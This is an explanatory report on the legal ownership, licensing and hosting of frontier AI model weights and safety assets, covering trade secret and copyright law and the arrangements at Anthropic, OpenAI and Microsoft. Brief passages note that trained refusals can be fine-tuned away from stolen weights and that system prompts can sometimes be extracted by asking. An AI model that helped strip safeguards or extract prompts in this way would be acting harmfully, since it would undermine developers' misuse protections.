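# Who owns and controls frontier AI model weights: corporate structure, creditors, acquirers and safety commitments

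## What are model weights and safety assets, and why does it matter which company holds them?

Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model. The model is a very large network of simple calculations, each of which multiplies its inputs by some of these numbers, and training adjusts the weights until the network gives useful answers. The final weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a full copy and enough computing power can run the model.

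A company normally owns that file. Companies borrow money, set up subsidiaries, get into trouble and change owners, and any of these events can determine who ends up with the weights. They can also determine who gets the tools a developer builds to keep a model safe. Most of these tools are separate from the model, so a new owner of the model may not get them. Ownership matters most for frontier models, the most capable models of their day. The leading US developers of these models are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google, Meta and xAI.

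### The file

Most leading developers keep their weights secret, so published models give the clearest view of a large model's file. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the document accompanying the Chinese model of that name, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or learned numbers. The blogger Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes. That is little more than half a byte per parameter, because Moonshot stores the weights in a compressed format. The file fits on one ordinary hard drive and would take about 21 minutes to copy over a ten-gigabit line, an ordinary speed in a data centre.

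Producing a weights file is expensive. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing capacity in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), though that sum covers running models for customers as well as training them. Someone who steals a finished model avoids nearly all of the cost of training it. RAND chose to study weights because they embody the computing, data and research that went into training, all of which anyone without the weights would have to pay for again.

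A thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the layout of the network before training. RAND thinks an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights. In 2024, it estimated the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), but the machines have to be large. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. A hobbyist with a laptop couldn't meet that requirement, but a government or a mid-sized company with a cloud account could.

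The developer also cannot get a copy back. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the loss, and a court would need to know who has the file before it could order deletion. Based on press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. Deliberate publication is also irreversible. Willison noted that the marketplace OpenRouter already offered Kimi K3 from seven providers by 27 July 2026. If Moonshot came to regret the release, it could do little more than stop serving the model itself.

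Weights are easier for their owner to control because they are stored in one place or a few. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with a developer's techniques and know-how, which are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A corporate group can assign a file to a chosen company, keep it on chosen machines and describe it in a contract, but it has much less control over what its engineers remember. That know-how is also very valuable: the paper reports that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Securing the weights therefore protects the current model better than it protects the developer's lead over competitors.

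### Safety assets

Some of a model's safeguards are in its weights, and the rest are outside the model. Training teaches the model to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can usually train those refusals away for a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which matched the company's restricted Mythos system in general intelligence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. The public release has safeguards that block high-risk queries in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and switch to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Moonshot compared Kimi K3 with its rivals on 80 in-house coding tasks, some of them about security, Fable 5 switched models 13 times and refused once. Moonshot attributed ten refusals by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to that model's "cyber guard". Someone who obtained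 only the weights of Fable 5 would have neither Opus 4.8 nor the software that switches to it.

Safety assets are what a developer needs to keep a model safe. There are seven main kinds, and if a model moves to a new owner without one of them, what it loses depends on which kind is missing.

- Misuse classifiers are programs, often smaller AI models, that read requests and answers and stop the dangerous ones. Without them the model's own trained refusals are the only barrier.
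- Monitoring systems look for patterns across many conversations or actions. A new holder who lacks them may never see an attack that somebody has broken into a thousand innocent-looking requests.
- Evaluation sets are the questions and tasks with which a developer measures dangerous abilities. Without the old ones, a new owner who modifies the model cannot easily tell whether it has become more dangerous than it was.
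- Red-team records describe the attacks that the developer's own testers tried, which of them worked and what fixed them. The new owner has to discover the same holes again, possibly after its customers do.
- Interpretability tools let researchers examine what goes on inside a model. Many fit one model only, so a buyer cannot just bring its own, and until it builds new ones it can judge the model only by its behaviour.
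- Signing keys are secret numbers with which a developer stamps a file, so that machines can check that it is genuine and unaltered. If the key stays behind, the new owner cannot issue an update that those machines will accept.
- Archived models are earlier versions. They give a developer something to return to when a new version misbehaves, and something to compare it with.

Some safety assets are dangerous in the wrong hands. Red-team records are close to a manual for attacking the model, and a thief with a signing key can pass off an altered model as the real one. A company therefore has reason to guard its safety assets almost as closely as its weights, and may hesitate to send them to a buyer it does not trust, even if the buyer would need them.

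Weights and safety assets might also be separated for commercial reasons. Weights can earn money from the first day, but a bidder for a failed company may not want to pay for a set of test questions about pathogens, which earns nothing. The law firm Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* divides an AI company's property into the underlying model, the weights the company has adjusted for its own use, the training and evaluation data, the software and the outputs, and treats the ownership of each as a separate question. A contract for the sale of "the model" could exclude most of these assets.

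### Owning, licensing, holding and controlling

When people say that a company "has" a model, they may mean any of four things. The company may own the weights, meaning it has the legal rights to them (mostly trade secret rights, which protect valuable information that the holder takes care to keep secret). It may have a licence, which is permission to use what someone else owns. It may hold a copy, meaning the file is on its machines. Or it may control the company that owns the weights, usually through votes to elect that company's directors.

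A different party can hold each of these four positions over one model. For example, an invented developer called Harrow has a parent company, Harrow Group, which has put the model's weights into a subsidiary, Harrow Models. A medical-software firm, Castell, pays to use the model in its products, and the weights file is stored on machines owned by a data-centre company, Dunmore.

| Party | Position | What it can do | What it cannot do |
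|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow Models | Owns the weights | Sell them, license them, sue a thief | Run the model without someone's machines |
| Castell | Has a licence | Use the model on the agreed terms | Sell the weights |
| Dunmore | Holds the copy | Delete the file, or let it leak | Lawfully use the model for itself |
| Harrow Group | Controls the owner | Replace the directors of Harrow Models | Sell the weights in its own name |

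If a thief breaks into Dunmore and copies the weights, he has a working model, even though Dunmore had no right to give him one. If Castell stops paying, it may lose its permission to use the model, even though no file moves. If an investor buys Harrow Group, the investor gains control over what happens to the model, but Harrow Models still owns the weights and its contract with Castell is unchanged. If Harrow Models sells the weights to an outside buyer, Harrow Group still controls Harrow Models, but the subsidiary now holds cash instead of the weights.

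Real arrangements mix these positions. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 has a copy and a licence but does not own the weights. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it distributed the weights of its unreleased models only to its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. It said outsiders reached its most capable models through an API, a connection that sends questions to a model and returns its answers. An API customer has permission to use the service but does not receive the weights. The developer can therefore cut off an API customer immediately, but not someone who holds a copy.

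### Companies, groups and creditors

A company is legally a person separate from its shareholders, with its own property and debts. A company that controls another is called its parent, the controlled company is a subsidiary, and a parent and everything it controls form a corporate group. OpenAI became a corporate group in 2019. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) recounts that the original nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors and kept ultimate control of it.

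Shareholders normally control a company through their votes. They elect the board of directors, which appoints the managers and makes the large decisions, including whether to sell the company. In young companies, venture investors often hold the deciding votes. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) cites a Delaware case in which one fund had more than 65% of a startup's stock and controlled its board. But voting power need not be proportional to investment. In Anthropic's initial public offering of November 2026, investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders together vote a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many Class A shares exist. The new shareholders have a stake in Anthropic's profits, but they do not own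 its weights and cannot outvote the founders on ordinary matters.

A special-purpose entity is a company or trust set up to hold one kind of asset or debt apart from everything else. Harrow Models would be one if it did nothing except own the weights. Investors also use these entities to sell stakes in AI companies. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) reports that some holders of earlier stakes in Anthropic were marketing them this way when the company went public. A buyer gets a share in a vehicle that has an interest in Anthropic, not ownership of a model.

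These divisions matter because of limited liability. Shareholders, including parent companies, can lose what they put into a company, but do not ordinarily have to pay its debts. If Harrow Models owes Dunmore more than it can pay, Dunmore cannot normally collect the rest from Harrow Group. A bank that has lent to Harrow Group can seek repayment from the group's shares in Harrow Models, but has no direct claim on the weights unless Harrow Models gave it one. Contracts can, however, take a whole group into account. The licence for Kimi K3 requires any business that sells access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue and that of its affiliates together pass $20 million in twelve months. A large group therefore cannot avoid this requirement by running the model through a small subsidiary.

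A creditor is anyone a company owes money to. A secured creditor has a lien, which is a right to take a particular asset if the debtor does not pay, much as a mortgage lender can take a house. An unsecured creditor has only the debtor's promise and shares whatever remains with others. An AI developer's suppliers can be creditors too. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses them, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic, so each is both an investor and a supplier, and could become a creditor.

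Some AI developers are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in its charter. This duty does not require directors to put safety first. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, identifies the company as Anthropic, PBC, a Delaware company.

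### Three tests

Any arrangement for holding weights and safety assets has to face three tests.

The first question is whether the company protects the weights from theft. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic has warned investors about hackers, nation-states and its own insiders, including people who might take a job under a false identity. Legal ownership will not stop any of them. Corporate structure matters here mainly because it affects how many companies have a copy of the weights, and which of them has the money and the duty to guard it.

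The second test is whether the arrangement keeps the weights from creditors and buyers, who can take them lawfully. A lender may seize the weights, a bankruptcy court may approve their sale, or a rival may buy the whole company. The danger is that the weights reach someone who never made the developer's safety promises and has none of its safety assets.

The third test is whether the arrangement protects the weights if the company changes its mind. Even without theft or seizure, the directors could decide to publish or sell the weights, switch off a costly safeguard, or delete an old model they had promised to keep. OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2015, had a for-profit arm with capped returns by 2019 and was planning a public benefit corporation by 2025, so even the structure meant to hold a company to its promises can change within a decade.

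An arrangement can pass one test and fail the others. Harrow Models, whose only business is owning the weights, may keep them out of reach of a bank that lent to Harrow Group. This structure does nothing to prevent theft at Dunmore, and it offers little protection if Harrow Group's leaders change their minds, because Harrow Group can replace Harrow Models' directors. Giving a spare copy to an independent custodian might help if the leaders change their minds, but it would add another place from which the weights could be stolen.

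## What legal rights protect weights, and which company in a group has them?

In the United States, trade secret law gives weights most of their legal protection, but only while they stay secret. Copyright probably does not cover them. Patents can cover the methods behind a model but not its weights, and a contract binds only the parties to it. Several companies in one group may be able to enforce these rights, and any of them can also put the rights at risk.

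### Trade secrecy

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue anyone who misappropriates it. Under the U.S. Code (2021), information qualifies as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. Secret weights easily meet this second requirement, since a competitor with the file would save the cost of training.

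The owner must then prove misappropriation, which means that someone acquired the secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of confidence, or used or disclosed it without permission. In *Can You Keep (An AI) Secret*, the lawyer Gatto (2026) lists weights among the parts of an AI system that may qualify as trade secrets. The right requires no registration and has no fixed term.

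The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets three similar conditions. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and the person lawfully in control of it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Keeping weights in many data centres, some of them belonging to other companies, does not necessarily fail the "reasonable measures" test, because the law does not demand perfect secrecy. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, says that prosecutors must prove the owner took reasonable measures, but need not prove that nobody ever disclosed the secret. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide by lawyers at Sidley Austin, courts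 look at the context and typically expect a combination of technical controls (encryption, tiered access, monitoring for extraction), internal rules and training, and confidentiality agreements.

The number of copies should therefore matter less than who can read each one and what those people have promised. In the invented Harrow group, Harrow Models could encrypt the file it sends to Dunmore's data centre, log every access and contractually forbid Dunmore from inspecting or copying it. If Harrow Models skipped these steps at one of twenty sites, a thief's lawyers could cite that site to argue that it had not taken secrecy seriously anywhere.

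Selling access to a model does not usually disclose the trade secret, because customers never receive the weights. Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a post on a law blog, notes that courts give a lot of credit to passwords, compiled code and restrictive terms of use. A system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives its model) has a weaker claim to secrecy, because a user can sometimes extract it just by asking. The medical AI company OpenEvidence has sued two competitors over alleged attempts to do this.

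Trade secrecy can also cover safety assets, such as red-team records and evaluation sets. If people wrote them, copyright may protect the text as well. The weights of a misuse classifier raise the same questions as the main model's. According to Chambers, copyright is unlikely to cover material that a model generated without a human author, which could include test questions written by a developer's own AI.

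Owners can win large awards in these cases. Gatto cites one of roughly $764 million in 2020 to Motorola Solutions against Hytera, a Chinese radio manufacturer, though the courts adjusted it on appeal.

### How a trade secret ends

Publishing a trade secret is the clearest way to lose it. Moonshot cannot claim that Kimi K3's weights are secret, since anyone may download them. OpenAI has published the weights of a few models but not those of its main ChatGPT models, so it can still claim that the unpublished weights are secret. A thief who publishes stolen weights is liable, but the weights may still lose trade secret protection once enough people have copies.

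A company can also lose trade secret protection by neglecting security. Baker Donelson warns that a company in financial trouble has often cut its security spending and staff, and may struggle to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. It could then lose its main right in the weights just when they are its most valuable asset.

A competitor may also develop the same thing independently or reverse-engineer a product it obtained lawfully, so a developer has no trade secret claim against a rival that trains an equally good model from scratch. Employees may leave and use their general skills, and a new employer isn't automatically liable for secrets they bring with them. xAI sued OpenAI over former xAI staff who had allegedly taken secrets, but a federal judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026, with permission to amend it. According to Gatto, xAI had not plausibly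 alleged that OpenAI itself had encouraged the theft or used the secrets.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Theft of trade secrets is also a federal crime. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes how he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's AI chips, networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The department does not list model weights among the copied material. While still at Google, Ding founded an AI company in China, Zhisuan, and told potential investors he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

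His lawyers argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported. But in January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

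In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence of that intent or knowledge but left the theft convictions standing, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The timing seems to have mattered. His order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, concerned what Ding knew or intended while he was copying the files. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only in late 2023, months after the copying.

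On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for the seriousness of the conduct. Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department wants the espionage convictions reinstated, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is challenging his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies.

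The theft convictions are mildly encouraging for owners of weights, because the jury accepted that Google had protected its files well enough even though Ding copied them for about a year without losing his job. His one-year prison sentence is a small deterrent compared with the value of a frontier model, although a judge might punish the theft of a complete model more severely.

### Copyright

Unlike trade secrecy, copyright would still protect a developer's weights after publication. The developer could sue anyone who copied them in breach of the licence, including people it had never dealt with. Without copyright, it has to rely on the licence as an ordinary contract.

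US copyright requires a human author, and Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that model weights probably lack one. Engineers choose the data and the method, but an automated and partly random process sets the billions of numbers. The US Copyright Office takes a similar view of text and pictures people generate with AI. In its 2023 guidance, the Office compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the user describes the result but the machine determines how to produce it. The Office kept this position in a January 2025 report, even for very detailed prompts.

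In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the basic rule that a work made by a machine alone cannot have copyright, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, according to the Garrett Ham Blog. But Thaler had claimed no human contribution, and both the case and the Copyright Office's guidance concerned what models produce, so they can be applied to weights only by analogy.

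The argument for copyright starts from the choices people make in training, such as which documents to use, how much of each kind to include, and which behaviour to reward. US law already protects an original selection or arrangement of facts or other unprotected material. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether choosing data, algorithms and parameters is enough to make someone the author of the weights. The fact that weights are just numbers is not a decisive objection, because compiled software is numerical too, as Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases* points out.

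However, compiled software is a translation of text that a programmer wrote, and weights are not. Copyright in a selection of documents would most naturally protect the collection, not the numbers that result from training on it. Henderson and Lemley accept that researchers can steer a model towards a political viewpoint or edit particular behaviours, but the model still learns most of its behaviour automatically. They also object that weights are in effect the procedure by which a model turns questions into answers, and copyright does not protect methods of operation. This objection would apply even if weights had a human author.

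A developer might argue instead that the weights contain a compressed copy of the training data. That argument would mostly help the data's other owners, since developers own little of it. It would also be awkward for companies that have told courts their models rarely reproduce their training data.

Chambers knew of no US decision by mid-2026 that squarely established copyright in weights, and a developer would be unwise to count on copyright protection. After its Llama weights leaked in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted the file. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the notices. The answer on copyright may differ in the United Kingdom, where the law names an author for computer-generated works.

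### Patents, database rights and contracts

Model weights, as bare numbers, are not patentable, but a specific improvement in how a model trains or runs may be. A patent owner, unlike the owner of a trade secret, can enforce its rights against someone who invented the same method independently. But the inventor has to disclose the method, and the Patent Office normally publishes an application within 18 months. Developers therefore commonly patent selected techniques and keep their weights secret.

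The European Union has a separate right for databases, which protects a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting their contents. The United States has no equivalent. Weights are a poor fit for the EU right because EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items that users can access individually, and a single weight has no meaning without the others.

Contracts can add restrictions that none of these rights provide. Harrow Models can forbid Dunmore to copy the file and Castell to use the model for surveillance, but it cannot enforce those promises against a stranger who finds the file online. Henderson and Lemley write that some US courts will not enforce a contract term that forbids copying that copyright law allows, so even a clear promise might be unenforceable.

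### Is distillation misappropriation?

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. A rival could open accounts with Harrow, ask its model millions of questions and train a new model on the replies. The new model would have some of the same abilities but different weights, and the rival would not have copied Harrow's weights file.

Harrow could argue that the rival got Harrow's secrets by trickery, particularly if it used false names or broke terms that forbid training competing models. Gatto describes a useful precedent, *Compulife v. Newman* (2024). A federal appeals court held that a confidential database of insurance rates could be a trade secret even though the public could see individual quotes, and that the defendants had taken it improperly by using a program to collect quotes in bulk. Similarly, each answer from Harrow's model might be public while the model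 itself is secret.

The rival would reply that it reverse-engineered a product it had lawfully bought access to. US trade secret law expressly permits reverse engineering, and Harrow gave the rival the answers. It is hard to say exactly what the secret is. If it is the numbers in the file, ordinary distillation does not acquire them, though researchers have reconstructed some models from enough queries, and the defence is weaker in those cases. If it is the model's general ability, trade secret law would start to protect products that anyone can buy and study, which it has never done.

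Otherwise lawful study might still be improper if it breaches the terms. In *C3.ai v. Cummins* (2024), a Delaware court refused to dismiss a claim that a customer had reverse engineered AI software supplied under a subscription agreement. At that early stage, the court did not decide whether the customer had done anything wrong.

A developer can sue for breach of contract only those who accepted its terms. If a customer posts the model's answers online, another company that never accepted the terms can train on them. Henderson and Lemley also think that antitrust law, or the rules against misuse of intellectual property, could defeat terms that restrict competition. When they wrote in December 2024, no developer had gone to court for damages or an injunction to enforce such terms. In May 2026 Gatto still described distillation as a new theory of misappropriation. A developer probably has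 its best case against a company that used fake accounts to collect answers in bulk, and its worst against one that trained on answers other people had published.

### Which company is the owner?

The US statute defines a trade secret's owner broadly, to include anyone with rightful legal or equitable title to the secret, or a licence in it. Equitable title is a claim that a court will recognise even though someone else has the formal title. Suppose Harrow Models licenses its weights to a sister company, Harrow Labs, to train the next version. Both companies may then count as owners, and either may be able to sue a thief.

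Castell's position is more doubtful. It has permission to use a service but never sees the weights, so a court might well decide that it has no licence in the secret. Harrow Group does not become an owner just by holding shares in Harrow Models. It can tell its subsidiary to sue, or it can take a licence itself.

Other laws have different rules on who can sue. In *Advanced Fluid Systems v. Huber* (2020), a federal appeals court held that under Pennsylvania's trade secret law a company in lawful possession of a secret could sue without owning it. The EU directive gives the right to the "holder", meaning whoever lawfully controls the secret. If a group operates in several countries, the subsidiary that can sue in one may therefore be unable to sue in another.

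It often makes sense for the owner and the operating company to sue together. If Harrow Models only holds the weights and Harrow Labs sells access to them, Harrow Labs is the company that loses customers after a theft, so a court could ask what Harrow Models has lost.

### How employees' work reaches the owner

Employees train the models, so the company needs a right to their work. Under patent law, the inventor is the first owner of an invention, and an employment contract normally transfers it to the company. A contract that says the employee "hereby assigns" inventions transfers them at once, while a promise to assign them later may require another document. Under copyright law, the employer generally counts as the author of what employees write as part of their jobs.

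Both rules can fail to cover the weights. The law firm KJK warns that standard assignment clauses have nothing to transfer when AI produces work without meaningful human authorship. A clause that covers only "inventions and works of authorship" would also leave out weights if they are neither. Trade secret protection does not require a human creator, so a careful contract would expressly name trade secrets, model weights, training data and evaluation material.

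In a corporate group, the researchers' employer may then have to transfer ownership of the work to another company in the group. Harrow's researchers might work for the parent or for a subsidiary in London, and their contracts transfer their work to that employer. Harrow Models needs a second agreement to get it from the employer. Without one, it may have trouble proving to a lender or buyer that it owns the weights.

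### Licences inside the group, and what happens when a company leaves

Companies under one parent can easily share a model without a written agreement. A court might infer a licence from their conduct, but it would have to guess at the terms. A written licence should state who may run and modify the weights, who owns the modified version, who may give a copy to a data centre, and who can sue. Ownership of modifications is particularly important because Harrow Labs may turn last year's weights into the model that earns all the revenue.

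The licence should also expressly forbid transfers. Baker Donelson notes that the holder of a nonexclusive patent or copyright licence generally cannot transfer it without the owner's consent, but Harrow Models cannot safely rely on that rule if weights have neither patent nor copyright protection.

One affiliate's carelessness can destroy the trade secret for the whole group. If Harrow Labs leaves the file on an open server and copies spread widely, Harrow Models loses its secret too, however well it guarded its own copy. If only a few people got the file, Harrow Models may still have a case, but it will have to show that it protected the file at Harrow Labs with access controls and a confidentiality agreement, as it would with an outside firm. Common ownership alone doesn't count as a precaution. Harrow Models could sue Harrow Labs for breaking the agreement, but any damages would only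 move money within the group.

Suppose Harrow Group sells its shares in Harrow Labs to a competitor. Harrow Labs is still the same legal person, so it normally keeps its licence and its copy of the weights. The competitor now controls a company that is licensed to use the model and might count as an owner of the trade secret under the US definition. Harrow Models can prevent this if the licence ends on a change of control and requires Harrow Labs to return or delete every copy. The licence should also specify who may sue over thefts before the sale.

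If Harrow Group sells Harrow Models instead, the weights go with it. Harrow Labs then depends on a licence from a company its parent no longer controls. If the group wrote that licence for its own convenience, the terms may let the new parent cancel it.

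## Who owns, licenses and hosts the weights at the leading developers?

No public register shows who owns a model's weights. The US Patent Office records transfers of patents, but there is no equivalent for trade secrets. Public companies have to list their significant subsidiaries, but not which of them owns what. Outsiders therefore rely on stock market filings, published licences and companies' announcements about their deals. These sources give fairly good information about who supplies the computers and, in OpenAI's case, who else has a licence. They contain much less about ownership, so for most of the five leading developers, outsiders have to infer who owns the weights.

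### Anthropic

Anthropic, PBC, the company that sold shares in November 2026, probably owns the weights of its Claude models. According to CBS News, it counted its models among its own intellectual property when it warned investors about hackers. This is weak evidence, because a company listing its risks need not distinguish itself from a subsidiary.

The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) called Anthropic a single corporate entity, unlike OpenAI, which has several companies. PitchBook wrote this before Anthropic's filing became public, and Anthropic has at least one subsidiary. Mint reports that Anthropic issued 846,840,960 of its own shares, a little under 5% of the total, to a public benefit company that it wholly owns. Thezvi describes this company as a fund whose shares carry no votes, so it seems unlikely to hold Claude's weights.

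Anthropic relies heavily on other companies' machines. Besides its contracts with Google and Amazon, it has committed $31 billion to Microsoft and up to $86 billion to two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by thezvi. It has also agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns xAI, up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Under the original SpaceX contracts of May 2026, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity in the Colossus and Colossus II data centres, according to SpaceX's description, which a commenter quoted in cachecow's forum thread *SpaceX S-1*. By October, Anthropic expected to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was running.

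These contracts do not show where Claude's weights are. A machine needs the weights in its memory to run the model, so any supplier whose machines run Claude has a copy on its premises, at least while the model is running. But Anthropic could use some of the rented machines for experiments with smaller models, so some suppliers may never have held its best model.

Google and Amazon also resell Claude, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A reseller needs Anthropic's permission to sell the service, but that permission need not include a right to take the weights and use them for something else. Reselling may still affect safety, because customers who buy Claude through a cloud company may face different checks from those who buy it directly. Anthropic has told investors that its checks on customers vary by access channel, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic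 S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic also warned that the big cloud providers compete with it through their own models.

Two suppliers, Google and the chip company Broadcom, agreed to buy $30 billion and $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Anthropic also has a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by what it calls strategic business partners. Owning shares or ordinary debt would not by itself entitle Google to use Claude's weights. Google would need a licence, and Anthropic has not announced one.

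### OpenAI

OpenAI's commercial business has been a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, since October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it, and Microsoft held about 27% immediately after the reorganisation, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*.

OpenAI Group may own the weights itself or may have put them in a subsidiary. OpenAI's announcements about its deal with Microsoft refer only to "OpenAI IP" (intellectual property), without naming the company that owns it. A stock market filing might eventually give more detail. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI submitted one confidentially to the regulator in June 2026. OpenAI has since put off its listing until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak.

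The Foundation's control does not by itself make it an owner or licensee of the weights, just as control did not make the invented Harrow Group one.

### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology

Microsoft's deal with OpenAI is the best documented case of a second company having rights over frontier weights. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). By 2023, OpenAI was sending Microsoft the weights of unreleased models.

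Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement when OpenAI reorganised, and Microsoft (2025) summarised its terms on 28 October 2025. The companies amended it on 27 April 2026 and published matching summaries that day (Microsoft, 2026; OpenAI, *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*). Several of the terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the companies define as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

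| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Licence through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Licence through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Research methods | Rights until a panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 if that comes first | OpenAI winds down transfers, except what Microsoft needs to sell products |
| Declaring AGI | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel verifies it | The companies drop the AGI clause |
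| Cloud | API products on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, until AGI | Any cloud, but normally Azure first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

The October agreement treated weights differently from research. Microsoft defined research IP as the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models. It excluded a model's architecture, its weights, the code that runs it, the code for fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular use), and any intellectual property related to data centre hardware and software. Microsoft kept its rights to all of these, apparently through 2032 for the weights. A company with its own data centres needs little else to run and modify a model without the developer's help.

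Models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use were an exception. They counted as research IP, so Microsoft's rights to them would end by 2030 at the latest, or sooner if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI could therefore affect how long Microsoft had rights to a model by deciding what the model was for. A developer may keep its most capable model internal for months, or never release it. Lockwood, in his notes on the deal, found the line between research IP and other IP unclear. It is particularly unclear for a model that starts as an internal tool and later becomes a product, or for a product that OpenAI distils from an internal model.

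Under the October terms, a declaration of AGI would no longer have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's models, because Microsoft's licence now included models made after AGI. The declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, its rights to research and its share of OpenAI's revenue. This gave OpenAI a strong financial reason to declare AGI early, which explains why Microsoft would want independent experts to check the declaration. By October, the AGI clause mostly threatened Microsoft's access to research, though The Irish Times describes it as a threat to Microsoft's access to the technology generally.

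In April Microsoft gave up exclusivity and no longer had to worry about AGI. A person familiar with its position told the newspaper that Microsoft had "royalty-free access to a frontier model" and a guaranteed share of revenue, which the newspaper puts at 20%. The newspaper also reports that Microsoft will keep a non-exclusive licence after 2032, but both companies say the licence ends in 2032, and their version is safer to follow.

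Microsoft's loss of exclusivity matters most for the weights. OpenAI may now grant licenses to other companies and serve all its products from any cloud. The Irish Times expected this to clear the way for OpenAI's $50 billion arrangement with Amazon, over which Microsoft had reportedly considered suing. If OpenAI runs its models on Amazon's machines, Amazon becomes another host, and possibly another licensee.

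OpenAI told the newspaper that it would stop transferring "frontier research IP" to Microsoft, apart from what Microsoft needs to sell products. If that phrase means what it did in October, Microsoft will no longer receive OpenAI's internal models, though it may keep what it already has. Neither company's April summary mentions research.

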